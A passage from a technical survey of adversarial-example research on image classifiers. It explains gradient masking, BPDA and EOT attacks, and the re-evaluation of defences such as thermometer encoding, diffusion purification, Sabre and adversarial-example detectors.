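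*Thermometer encoding* shows the method on a real defence. It replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, position k holds a 1 if the value exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. This was meant to break up the nearly linear behaviour that makes networks easy to attack. Ordinary gradient descent does not work through the encoding because its values jump from 0 to 1, so the designers wrote a special attack for such inputs. Under that attack, a network with the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

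Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a continuous ramp on the backward pass. Accuracy under attack fell to 1% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, no better than an undefended network.

Shattering can also come from arithmetic. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied applied the function log(exp(y)) to its output. Mathematically, this returns y unchanged, but computing it made the gradients numerically unstable, and removing the function broke the defence.

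### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Some defences make a random choice each time they classify an input, so the gradient changes from run to run. An attacker who calculates the gradient only once learns how to fool one random version of the model, but the defence uses a different version on the next input.

Suppose a randomised defence gives a pixel a gradient of +3 or −1, each half the time. On average the gradient is +1, so raising the pixel raises the average loss. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so with a single sample it moves the pixel the wrong way half the time and makes no progress on average. If the attacker averages ten samples and j of them are +3, their sum is 3j − (10 − j) = 4j − 10, which is negative only if j is 0, 1 or 2. The probability of moving the pixel the wrong way is then (1 + 10 + 45)/1024, or about 5.5%. With 100 samples, it is below one in a million.

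This averaging is expectation over transformation, or EOT. If t is a random transformation, the attacker wants to raise the loss averaged over t, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The same holds for the model's outputs:

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Each of the k terms uses a fresh random draw. Each attack step then requires k gradients instead of one, but the attacker needs to know only the distribution of the random choices, not their values.

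*Stochastic activation pruning*, the CIFAR-10 defence mentioned earlier, randomly switches off neurons with probabilities that depend on the size of their activations, then scales up the remaining activations. Its designers tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used an iterative attack that added up ten gradients at every step. They also fixed a numerical fault that made the gradients explode when the defence divided by numbers close to zero. Their attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

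Another randomised defence resizes and pads the image. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, but EOT also reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

An attack needs more averaging when the random versions of a defence disagree more. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that PGD without EOT averaging was extremely effective against randomised ensembles of ordinarily trained networks. The networks shared an architecture, and PGD found alterations that fooled all of them.

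### Vanishing or exploding gradients and reparameterisation

Some defences run a long loop before classifying, for example to move the input step by step towards something that looks like an ordinary image. The gradient through this loop can be useless even when every step is differentiable, because by the chain rule it is a product with one factor per step. Over 100 steps, factors of 0.9 multiply the gradient by about 0.00003, and factors of 1.1 multiply it by nearly 14,000.

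Reparameterisation avoids differentiating through the loop. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then writes the image as x = h(z) and searches over z using the gradient of f(h(z)).

For example, suppose the loop moves any point in the plane to the nearest point on a circle of radius 1. The attacker can set h(z) = (cos z, sin z) and search over the angle z. Every candidate is already on the circle, so the loop returns it unchanged, and the attacker can leave the loop out when computing gradients. The attacker must still keep h(z) within the budget around the original input.

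The method fails if the real loop changes these points. This happened with the purifier that kept 55%. Its generator could produce adversarial examples, but the purifier's imperfect search for the nearest image the generator could produce altered them. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time.

Masking can also occur in networks without a loop or any non-differentiable part. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* reports strong masking in networks with an added convolutional front end that is fully differentiable. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studied classifiers for marks on voting papers, found masking in an ordinary ResNet-20, a standard small image network. One iterative attack left the network with 16% accuracy even at a budget of 255/255, which allows the attacker to replace the whole image. The attack used the cross-entropy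 loss, and the study used other loss functions to overcome the problem.

### A defence designed to resist BPDA

After the 2018 results, some researchers still tried to defend models by spoiling gradients. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) aimed to make adversarial examples hard to find rather than eliminate them. They argued that earlier defences had failed because attackers could approximate the hidden gradient, so they proposed destroying the gradient instead.

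Xiao and colleagues replace the activation function, which processes each layer's outputs before they reach the next layer, with *k-winners-take-all*. It keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. If k = 1 and a layer produces (2.00, 1.99), the next layer receives (2.00, 0). If a tiny change in the image turns the outputs into (1.99, 2.00), the next layer receives (0, 2.00), and everything after it may change. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even small changes in the input's direction almost certainly alter which outputs are kept. They argue that training still works because such jumps are much rarer when the weights change than when the input does.

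They knew of no smooth stand-in that BPDA could use. They reasoned that even if one existed, the attacker would have to use it in every layer, and the errors would quickly build up.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked Xiao and colleagues' defence without using a stand-in. They plotted the loss near a test image and found plateaus separated by sudden jumps. The gradient at a point gives only the slope of its plateau, so it misses the jumps at the edges. At each of the attack's 100 steps, they therefore estimated the average slope over a wider region, using 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255. This resembles EOT, except that the attacker supplies the randomness. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, Xiao and colleagues had reported 13.1% accuracy for a network with ordinary training and 50.0% for one with adversarial training. The new attack reduced these to 0% and 0.16%.

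The original evaluation included transfer attacks from an independently trained copy, which Xiao and colleagues considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Attacks that query the defended model itself would have been a better check. AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that includes one of this kind, exposed most of the defence's weakness by reducing the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' network to 18.50%. An attack designed specifically for the defence exposed nearly all of its weakness.

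### How masking can spoil adversarial training

The 0.16% accuracy is surprising because adversarial training works on its own. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network is still about 44% accurate under AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget. Adding k-winners-take-all appears to have removed nearly all of the benefit of adversarial training.

Thermometer encoding also looked stronger than it was. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% with the original attack but found 30% with BPDA. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the encoding lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, although it had appeared to raise it by 30.

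Adversarial training adjusts the weights to the alterations its own attack finds. If the defence masks the gradients, that attack finds mostly harmless alterations, so the network learns to classify those correctly and gets little training on harmful ones.

Adversarial training can also make the masking worse. It can reduce the loss on attacked images either by making the network classify them correctly throughout the perturbation budget or by making the attack miss errors that still exist. The training loss is low in both cases, and so is the measured error if the evaluator uses the same attack. A stronger attack at test time reveals the difference, but by then the network has been trained on the wrong inputs. The score of a defence combined with adversarial training therefore means little without the score of adversarial training alone under an equally strong attack.

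### Ensemble everything everywhere

A more recent defence, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), combines several of these effects. It converts each image into four versions, with resolutions from 32×32 down to 4×4, and adds random noise, shifts and colour changes to each. One network classifies all four together. Small classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers also make predictions, since an attack that fools the last layer often leaves the earlier ones unaffected.

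A voting rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It first subtracts each predictor's highest logit from all of that predictor's logits. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest value that any predictor gave the class from all the values for that class. Finally, it takes the median or the third-highest value for each class, so that no single predictor can decide the outcome.

At a budget of 8/255, the strongest version without adversarial training scored 71.9% on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar small images in 100 classes. The best published models, which used adversarial training, scored 73.7% and 42.7%. With light adversarial training, the new defence reached 78.1% and 51.3%.

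Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their model with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models, on 128 CIFAR-10 images and 512 CIFAR-100 images. They considered accidental gradient masking very unlikely. They also noted that attacks on their model produced changes a person could recognise as the target class, and proposed that models with this property tend to be robust.

The headline figures are questionable even without a new attack. For the CIFAR-100 model, the published accuracy is 48.2%, but the results also list 37.3% after the second of AutoAttack's two attacks. The higher figure seems to come from running the attacked images through the randomised network again, which gives it another chance to classify some of them correctly.

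CrossMax is designed to be hard to attack with gradients. The median passes on the gradient of only one or two predictors per class, and once the attack has changed their outputs, the median switches to another predictor. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as a cat-and-mouse game and count it as a strength. In *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, Jordan tested the voting rule separately, with ten networks. PGD against the CrossMax ensemble left 77.8% accuracy, but an ordinary ensemble of the same networks classified 78.4% of those images correctly, so the attack had produced poor adversarial examples. Jordan then ran PGD on the ordinary ensemble and gave the resulting images to CrossMax, which classified only 2.2% correctly. This test leaves out the random changes and multiple resolutions used in the full defence, so it does not measure that defence's overall robustness.

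*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), by Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, attacked the whole defence and traced the masking to both the randomness and CrossMax. In its corrected version, accuracy falls from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100 and from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10. So even when changes look meaningful to a person, the gradients may not lead an attacker to the nearest adversarial example.

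The correction was necessary because the first version had reported accuracy close to zero. Fort (2025) found the mistake in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in rounds, and each round kept the image within 8/255 of the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change therefore reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and could reach 160/255 after twenty. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the error. Checking the final distance from the original image would have caught it.

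Fort also objects that the re-evaluation used a demonstration model from a public notebook. For a stronger model on CIFAR-100, with attacks kept within the budget, he reports a preliminary accuracy above 20%. This figure and the 14% are upper bounds for different models, so neither is final. But both are well below the published 48%, and the 14% is also far below the 42.7% of the adversarially trained model that the defence was supposed to have beaten.

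His other objection concerns what counts as a successful attack. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of possible classes. Most people agreed with the model's wrong answers, taking a house for a road and a sea for a mountain. If the attack changes what people see in an image, the true label has changed too, so the image is not an adversarial example. Two images and a short list of answers cannot show how often this happens. Measuring that would require showing people a random sample of the successful attacks alongside the unaltered images, without suggesting the target class.

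## How well do preprocessing and purification defences survive re-evaluation?

Defences that transform the input before classifying it are especially prone to gradient masking, because the attacker's gradient has to pass through the transformation. Their published scores have often fallen sharply when re-tested, from the image filters of 2018 to recent purifiers built on diffusion models. Researchers still disagree about how much of the remaining scores reflects real robustness.

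### What the attacker has to differentiate

In a preprocessing defence f(g(x)), the attacker needs the gradient through both the classifier f and the transformation g. By the chain rule, this is

∇ₓ L( f(g(x)), y ) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L( f(u), y ) at u = g(x)

The right-hand factor is the classifier's ordinary gradient at the transformed image. J(x) is the Jacobian of g, a table of how much each output pixel changes with each input pixel. The classifier often has no robustness of its own, so its gradient is easy to obtain and very useful to the attacker. The defence's score then depends on how well the attacker can deal with J(x).

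Athalye and colleagues note that if the preprocessor is smooth, differentiating through both it and the classifier is often enough to break the defence. Where the preprocessor's derivatives are zero, random or numerically useless, attackers use BPDA, which replaces the preprocessor with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or EOT, which averages gradients over the preprocessor's randomness.

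### Four early defences

In 2018, Guo and colleagues proposed five transformations of ImageNet photographs as defences. Three are simple: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colours, and JPEG compression. The other two rebuild the picture. Total variance minimisation drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly, and image quilting replaces small patches with patches from clean images. The strongest transformations kept accuracy above 60% under the designers' best attack. The designers' white-box attacks failed, and they attributed much of this to the attacker not knowing the random choices.

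Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping, BPDA with the identity function against colour reduction and JPEG, and both methods against the other two defences. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest defence at the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues considered, and the model gave every image the wrong label the attacker chose. Quilting may hold up better under a different threat model, in which the attacker does not know exactly how the defender quilts.

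Xie and colleagues resized each ImageNet photograph from 299 pixels a side to a random size of up to 330, then placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. Their strongest attack optimised one alteration against a small, fixed set of combinations, and the network still classified 32.8% of the attacked images correctly because the alteration had overfitted to that set. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) draws new combinations at every step, so it needs only a sample of the 12,528. It reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack had to succeed in all ten of ten trials.

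PixelDefend uses a generative model that assigns a probability to every image. It changes the input, within the perturbation budget, to make it more probable. Song and colleagues, who designed it, reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. They ruled out an attack on the whole system because the gradients would vanish and require too much computation. BPDA avoids both problems by treating the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients, and it reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make the classifier more robust.

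Defense-GAN, tested on MNIST, uses a generator that turns a short list of numbers, z, into a picture of a digit. The defence searches for the z whose picture is closest to the input and classifies that picture instead. Its designers attacked it by differentiating through the entire search. With no limit on how much an image could be altered, their attack caused errors on fewer than 5% of images for the strongest model. An attacker with no limit can replace a 3 with a genuine 7, so this result showed only that the attack had failed.

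Athalye and colleagues searched among the generator's own pictures, minimising

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is low when the classifier makes an error. This found an adversarial example for every image, with an average change of 0.0027 in normalised L2 distance, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. A perfect search would return these pictures unchanged, and the classifier would get them wrong. The real search alters them, so the attack on the actual system used BPDA and succeeded 45% of the time.

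The remaining 55% therefore does not support Defense-GAN's premise that projecting an image onto the generator's output removes adversarial changes. If the premise were right, a more accurate search would strengthen the defence, but here it would remove the remaining protection. The 55% is also an upper bound, because an attack that modelled the search errors better might lower it.

### How diffusion purification works

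A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. Purification uses the same model to clean an existing image. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. It begins by adding noise in small steps:

xₜ = √αₜ · xₜ₋₁ + √(1 − αₜ) · εₜ

Here εₜ is fresh Gaussian noise and αₜ is slightly below 1. If ᾱₜ is the product of all the α values up to step t, the noisy image is √ᾱₜ · x plus noise with standard deviation √(1 − ᾱₜ). The model then works backwards:

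xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · [ xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t) ] + σₜ · zₜ

The network ε_θ estimates the noise in the current image, and each step subtracts part of that estimate and adds a little new noise zₜ. The defender chooses how much noise to add before denoising begins. Too little leaves the alteration in place, and too much erases the image's content.

The noise drowns out the alteration only in individual pixels, contrary to the usual explanation. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and ᾱ is 0.9. An L-infinity change of 8/255 is 0.063 on this scale and shrinks to 0.060, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.316, about five times as much. Over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, however, the alteration has an L2 length of 0.060 × 55.4, or about 3.3, while the noise still has a standard deviation of only 0.316 in any single direction. The alteration is therefore about ten times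 larger than the noise along its own direction, so the protection has to come mainly from the denoising network.

The denoiser in a purification defence can make mistakes too. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argue that an attacker who differentiates through the whole system effectively targets the denoiser rather than the classifier. The attack steers the denoiser towards images that the classifier gets wrong, so the theory that purified images follow the distribution of natural ones no longer applies.

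Computing this gradient takes a lot of memory and computation. DiffPure runs its network about 100 times per image, and ordinary software stores the intermediate results of every run until the backward pass, so if one run needs a gigabyte, the gradient needs 100 gigabytes. Gradient checkpointing stores only the images between denoising steps, which take up about a megabyte in total for CIFAR-10, and recalculates the rest one step at a time. The purifier's randomness multiplies the computation. An attack with 200 steps and 20 random draws per attack step needs 4,000 gradients, or 400,000 runs of the denoiser for a single image, not counting the backward passes.

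A purifier can look robust because its gradients are hard to compute. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that purifiers with a short diffusion process were easier to break, and attributed this to their gradients being easier to compute. A longer process lowered clean accuracy, so the best measured robustness came from a moderate length.

### One defence, several scores

The original DiffPure evaluation used AutoAttack with the adjoint method, which saves memory by approximating the gradient, and reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) recommended PGD with EOT and gradients through the full process, and estimated accuracy at 46.84%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also gave the attacker the actual noise values, which left 16.8% accuracy according to *Demystifying Adversarial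 Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025).

| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Gradient through the purifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | Identity function as a stand-in | 81.45% |
| AutoAttack, original evaluation | Adjoint approximation | 70.64% |
| PGD with EOT | Full process | 46.84% |
| PGD with the noise known to the attacker | Full process, fixed noise | 16.8% |

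BPDA broke PixelDefend but is the weakest attack in this table. Its use of the identity function to approximate the purifier works well only if the purifier passes small changes through almost unaltered. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that on clean images, blurring filters and JPEG stay close to the identity, while diffusion purifiers make large, structured changes.

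The way gradients were calculated also affected how well attacks transferred between purifiers. Perturbations of up to 4/255 were optimised on a simplified diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tested on other purifiers without querying them. When the gradient calculation treated the purifier as the identity function, the attack fooled the classifier on 77.6% of images behind a mean filter but only 15.8% behind DiffPure. Using gradients through the simplified purifier raised these rates to 94.2% and 63.6%. All the systems shared one undefended classifier, which helps transfer, but attacks optimised on the mean filter succeeded on only 7.4% of images behind DiffPure. A good stand-in for the purifier therefore mattered much more than the shared classifier.

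*ADBM* (2024) used more attack steps and random draws, and obtained 45.83% for DiffPure with a larger classifier, compared with 51.13% under Lee and Kim's method. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) questioned averaging over a purifier's random runs. Some runs are much easier to fool than others, and an average over all of them can point in a direction that fools few. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable runs, and they report that it works within 10 to 30 steps.

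Kassis and colleagues found faults in all the earlier gradient code, including that of *DiffHammer*:

- Attacks averaged too few random draws, partly because the standard AutoAttack code purified them one at a time.
- A widely used library could round the time steps differently on the forward and backward passes, so the gradient belonged to a slightly different computation.
- Some purifiers use the original input to guide the denoising, and earlier code left out the gradient through this route.

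They corrected these faults, ran up to 128 draws in parallel and counted an image as broken if any of several purifications failed. Robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. They also concluded that the special techniques of *DiffAttack* and *DiffHammer* make the attack weaker than plain gradients do. This is consistent with the transfer experiment of Wang, Zheng and colleagues, in which plain PGD with EOT succeeded against DiffPure on 63.6% of the images, compared with 60.0% for *DiffAttack* and 47.2% for *DiffHammer*.

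Kassis and colleagues' paper also contains an attack that brings accuracy close to 0%, and *TARO* (2026) found that a DiffPure variant had 0.0% accuracy under this attack. The attack makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and limits them by a measure of perceived similarity instead of a norm. These results are strong evidence against using these purifiers where attackers can make such changes, but they do not refute a claim of robustness within the L-infinity budget.

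New record claims still depend on which attack the reader looks at. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, add much more noise than DiffPure and pull the result back towards the input. They report the following for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all with the same type of classifier:

| Defence | PGD (with EOT for purifiers) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 46.84% | 63.06% |
| *NADD* | 59.52% | 71.09% |
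| Best adversarially trained network listed | 66.01% | 63.38% |

Each figure in the table is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the comparison should use the lower one in each row. On that basis, adversarial training leads *NADD* by 63.38% to 59.52%, although *NADD* is almost eight points ahead under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the stronger test for the adversarially trained network and the weaker one for both purifiers. *NADD*'s record of 44.23% on ImageNet comes from AutoAttack alone. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks designed for their own purification method to future work.

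### How to score a random defence

Most evaluations of random purifiers purify each final image only once. Kassis and colleagues call this statistically invalid, because one run reveals little about how often the defence fails on a given image. But averaging single runs over many images gives a fair estimate of the error rate per submission, as long as the attack did not use the noise from those runs to select its images. With the commonly used 512 test images, the standard error is about two percentage points. The main limitation of this method is that it assumes an attacker submits each image only once.

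If the attacker can try again, the evaluator should count an image as broken when any of N purifications fails. For an image with an error rate of p per try, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each independent try has probability p = 0.1 of defeating the defence, the probability that at least one of N = 10 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A defence that looks 90% accurate on one try can therefore be only about 35% accurate over ten.

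The calculation assumes that every image has the same error rate. If instead a tenth of the images always fail and the rest never do, ten tries break no more images than one try does. An average error rate of 10% can therefore mean a failure rate anywhere from 10% to 65% over ten tries, so the evaluator has to measure it. The evaluator should also test unaltered images ten times each, because a purifier with 90% clean accuracy may fail on many of those at least once. Otherwise, the attack's score will include errors that the defence would have made without an attack.

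The right N depends on the application. *DiffHammer* usually sets N to ten, to model an attacker who tries to log in repeatedly until the system blocks them. Kassis and colleagues point out that a spammer faces no such limit.

A defender can also purify several copies of an input and take a majority vote on the classifications. If each of 11 copies has an independent 10% chance of error, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If an attacker raises that chance to 60%, the majority is wrong about 75% of the time. Because the attacker now has to fool more than half of the runs instead of one, voting changes the defence, and the evaluator must attack the whole system with voting included. Voting also multiplies the running time. Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.13 seconds for DiffPure on one ImageNet photograph, so 11 copies run one after another would take about 45 seconds. Kassis and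 colleagues recommend voting but found that it gives only partial robustness to norm-bounded attacks.

The evaluator should score the final images on noise that the attack has not seen. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on images of web pages, did this with 32 new noise draws, and accuracy changed by at most 2.6 points. However, the attack had not converged on every defence. When the evaluators ran it longer on 20 pages, one purifier's accuracy fell by another 15 points.

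### Where the remaining robustness comes from

Liu and Wei tested whether purification restores the clean image. They attacked CIFAR-10 images, purified them and measured the L2 distance to the originals, which rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards. The purified images were also less like the originals than the attacked images were, by a standard measure of visual similarity.

Most of this movement comes from the purifier's own noise. When Liu and Wei purified one image repeatedly, the results spread over a radius of about 3.3. They then fixed the noise and purified many slightly altered versions of the image. The purifier moved this whole neighbourhood of images to a new place and shrank their distance from their centre from about 1.0 to about 0.24. Shrinking gives protection because it weakens the attacker's alteration before it reaches the classifier. Liu and Wei found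 that purifiers that shrank the neighbourhood more were more robust when the attacker knew the noise.

They attribute the rest of the measured robustness to gradient masking caused by randomness, which EOT does not remove. For DiffPure, that would be about 30 points, the difference between 46.84% and 16.8%.

Some of those 30 points may be legitimate, however. Suppose a defence tosses a coin to choose between two networks, and the attacker can fool either one, but no single alteration fools both. An attacker who knows the result of the toss always succeeds, while one who doesn't know it succeeds half the time. Better gradients would not help the second attacker find an alteration that doesn't exist. A reasonable threat model lets the defender keep fresh random numbers secret, so 16.8% measures something different from 46.84%, namely how much protection remains without that secrecy.

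Gradient masking would mean that one alteration could fool the classifier on most draws, but attacks had failed to find it. This is plausible because better gradient code and more draws have repeatedly lowered DiffPure's score. An experiment by Wang, Zheng and colleagues also supports it, since their alterations fooled the classifier behind DiffPure on most images without access to DiffPure's gradients or noise. Nobody has shown how much of the 30 points each of the two explanations accounts for. To find out, evaluators would need to keep increasing the number of draws and attack steps until the one-draw accuracy stopped falling.

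### Why realistic compression is hard to attack

Compression raises the same question without the randomness. A lossy compressor discards some of an image's detail, which may also remove an adversarial change. JPEG offers little protection once the attacker uses a differentiable version of it. Newer compressors are neural networks, and some learn to make the reconstructed image look realistic, for example by generating plausible leaves where the original texture was lost.

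Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, compared low-realism and high-realism versions of such compressors in front of an ImageNet classifier. They report the accuracy under the most effective attack they tried:

| Compressor | 4/255, low realism | 4/255, high realism | 8/255, low realism | 8/255, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior (low), HiFiC (high) | 0.98% | 11.83% | 0.02% | 6.65% |
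| MRIC | 26.68% | 39.00% | 12.20% | 21.10% |
| CRDR | 16.30% | 34.50% | 8.60% | 21.18% |

JPEG kept 5.19% accuracy at 4/255 and 0.24% at 8/255. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism gives inherent robustness, because the rebuilt pictures stay close to natural images and the invented detail covers the alteration. They reject gradient masking as the cause. The neural compressors are deterministic and differentiable, and the attacks included BPDA with a second network trained to imitate the compressor, as well as gradients taken from a less realistic setting of the same compressor. Accuracy falls steadily as the allowed perturbation grows, reaching between 2% and 8% for the realistic versions at 16/255, so the gradients clearly help the attacks to some extent.

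However, unless stated otherwise, the attacks ran for only 10 steps of PGD, while white-box attacks at these budgets generally need 100 to 1,000 steps to converge. Räber and colleagues tested MRIC, the compressor with the highest score at 4/255, only with PGD. Its 39.00% is almost the same as the 39.11% that Nguyen and colleagues list for an adversarially trained ImageNet network at the same budget, but that network's score was measured under AutoAttack, a much harder test. The experiment shows that realistic compression slows an attack down, but not whether adversarial examples are absent or only take longer to find. Running the same attacks for 1,000 steps would do much to settle this.

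### Sabre and the case for reading the code

Sometimes the evaluation code is at fault. In 2024, IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, accepted Sabre, a preprocessing defence that filters the input and passes it to an adversarially trained classifier. Its designers, Diallo and Patras, reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%.

In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found signs of error in Sabre's published results. Sabre kept about 93% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey. On a dataset of spoken commands, its accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. The adversarially trained network used for comparison on MNIST had about 30% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, where such networks normally keep around 90%.

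The cause was one line of code that wrapped Sabre's filter in BPDA with the identity function. BPDA is meant to overcome gradient masking, but the filter is already differentiable, so the wrapper caused masking by replacing a useful gradient with a poor one. Carlini removed the wrapper and reran the original evaluation. Accuracy on MNIST fell below 5%, and to 0% when the attack ran for 100 steps instead of 7. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0%.

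The designers accepted that the attack worked and released three more versions of the code, which Carlini broke in turn:

- The second version rounded the pixel values with a function that was meant to be differentiable. Its slope was negative almost everywhere, so the gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. BPDA, now in the right place, succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images, though on a model that Carlini had trained because the designers had not supplied one.
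- The third version rounded values to eight levels, which made the gradient zero and produced an apparent 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Carlini left out the rounding while computing the attack and restored it for the final test. Accuracy fell to 0% on the designers' own model.
- The fourth version had no rounding, and PGD raised its accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the sign of the attack's step, and accuracy fell to 4%. He did not establish why the gradients pointed backwards.

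In their reply, the designers said that they had used BPDA only to guarantee differentiability. They said accuracy was higher under attack because more noise triggers stronger filtering, which also removes noise already present in the original data. They considered gradient-free attacks outside their threat model. Carlini answered that any attacker who can compute a gradient can also ignore it, so a white-box threat model includes those attacks.

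The paper showed warning signs, but readers could find the misplaced wrapper only in the code, because the paper described Sabre as differentiable from end to end. Even the code left some doubt about which version the designers had tested. They first said that rounding was a necessary part of Sabre that they had left out by mistake, and later that the version without rounding matched the original experiments. When Carlini ran that version against the reference PGD attack, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 100%, whereas the paper had reported 93%.

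## How should defences that detect and reject inputs be judged?

A detector can reject an input instead of labelling it, so an evaluator has to count both the attacks it stops and the ordinary inputs it rejects. Many papers on detectors omit one of these counts, or report results that hold only for attacks not designed to evade the detector.

### Robust accuracy with rejection

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls a detector robust on a test image if it classifies the unaltered image correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within the budget. With ⊥ standing for a rejection, the share of such images is

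robust accuracy with rejection = (1/n) Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ + δ) ∈ {yᵢ, ⊥} ]

A detector that rejects everything scores 0%, because it fails the first condition on every image. Classifiers and detectors can be compared on the same scale, because a detector that never rejects an input scores its ordinary robust accuracy. As with classifiers, any one attack gives only an upper bound on the true score.

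An attack succeeds on an image only if a single altered version both gets a wrong label and escapes rejection, so the evaluator has to check both conditions on the same version. Suppose an attack makes the classifier wrong on 60% of images, and the detector accepts 40% of the altered images. The attack's success rate could be anywhere from 0%, if none of the accepted images are misclassified, to 40%, if all of them are.

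The measure does not penalise a defence for rejecting an altered image, even when the alteration is harmless. A detector that rejected every photograph with slight camera noise could therefore score well on a test set of noise-free images and be useless in practice. To avoid this, the unaltered test images need to resemble the inputs that the system will receive.

### What detection rates leave out

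Most papers treat detection as a separate yes-or-no task. The detector gives each input a score and rejects inputs that score above a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it rejects, and the true-positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of adversarial examples it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both. A ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold. The area under it, the ROC-AUC, is the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random clean input. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

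A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless at a low false-positive rate. Suppose a detector rejects images that score above a threshold. If 10% of clean images score higher than every adversarial example and the other 90% score lower than all of them, the AUC is 0.9. But at a false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold lies above every adversarial example, so the detector catches none. Carlini and Wagner object to overall accuracy for a similar reason. A detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful if it never rejects a clean image, and worthless if it rejects many. They recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

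Detection rates also depend on which attack produced the images. Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, compared eight detectors that protect CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. They attacked ImageNet photographs within an L-infinity budget of 3/255 and measured how many of the successful attacks each detector caught. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and here it used either the cross-entropy loss or a loss based on differences between logits:

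| Detector | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logit differences | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSR | 98.79% | 18.55% | 98.99% |
| TTP | 99.77% | 59.08% | 99.64% |
| Defend-CLIP | 0.10% | 53.91% | 0.26% |
| VoteAlign | 100.00% | 99.48% | 100.00% |

None of these attacks took the detectors into account, yet changing the loss function cut CSR's detection rate by 80 percentage points. AutoAttack did not expose this weakness because its standard version starts with the cross-entropy attack and runs the later attacks only on images that the first fails to break. Most of its adversarial examples therefore come from the first attack, whether or not a detector would catch them. When a defence includes a detector, the evaluator should run every attack on every image and count an image as broken if any attack produces a misclassified version that the detector accepts. By that rule, CSR protects at most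 about 19% of the images for which the attacks cause a misclassification.

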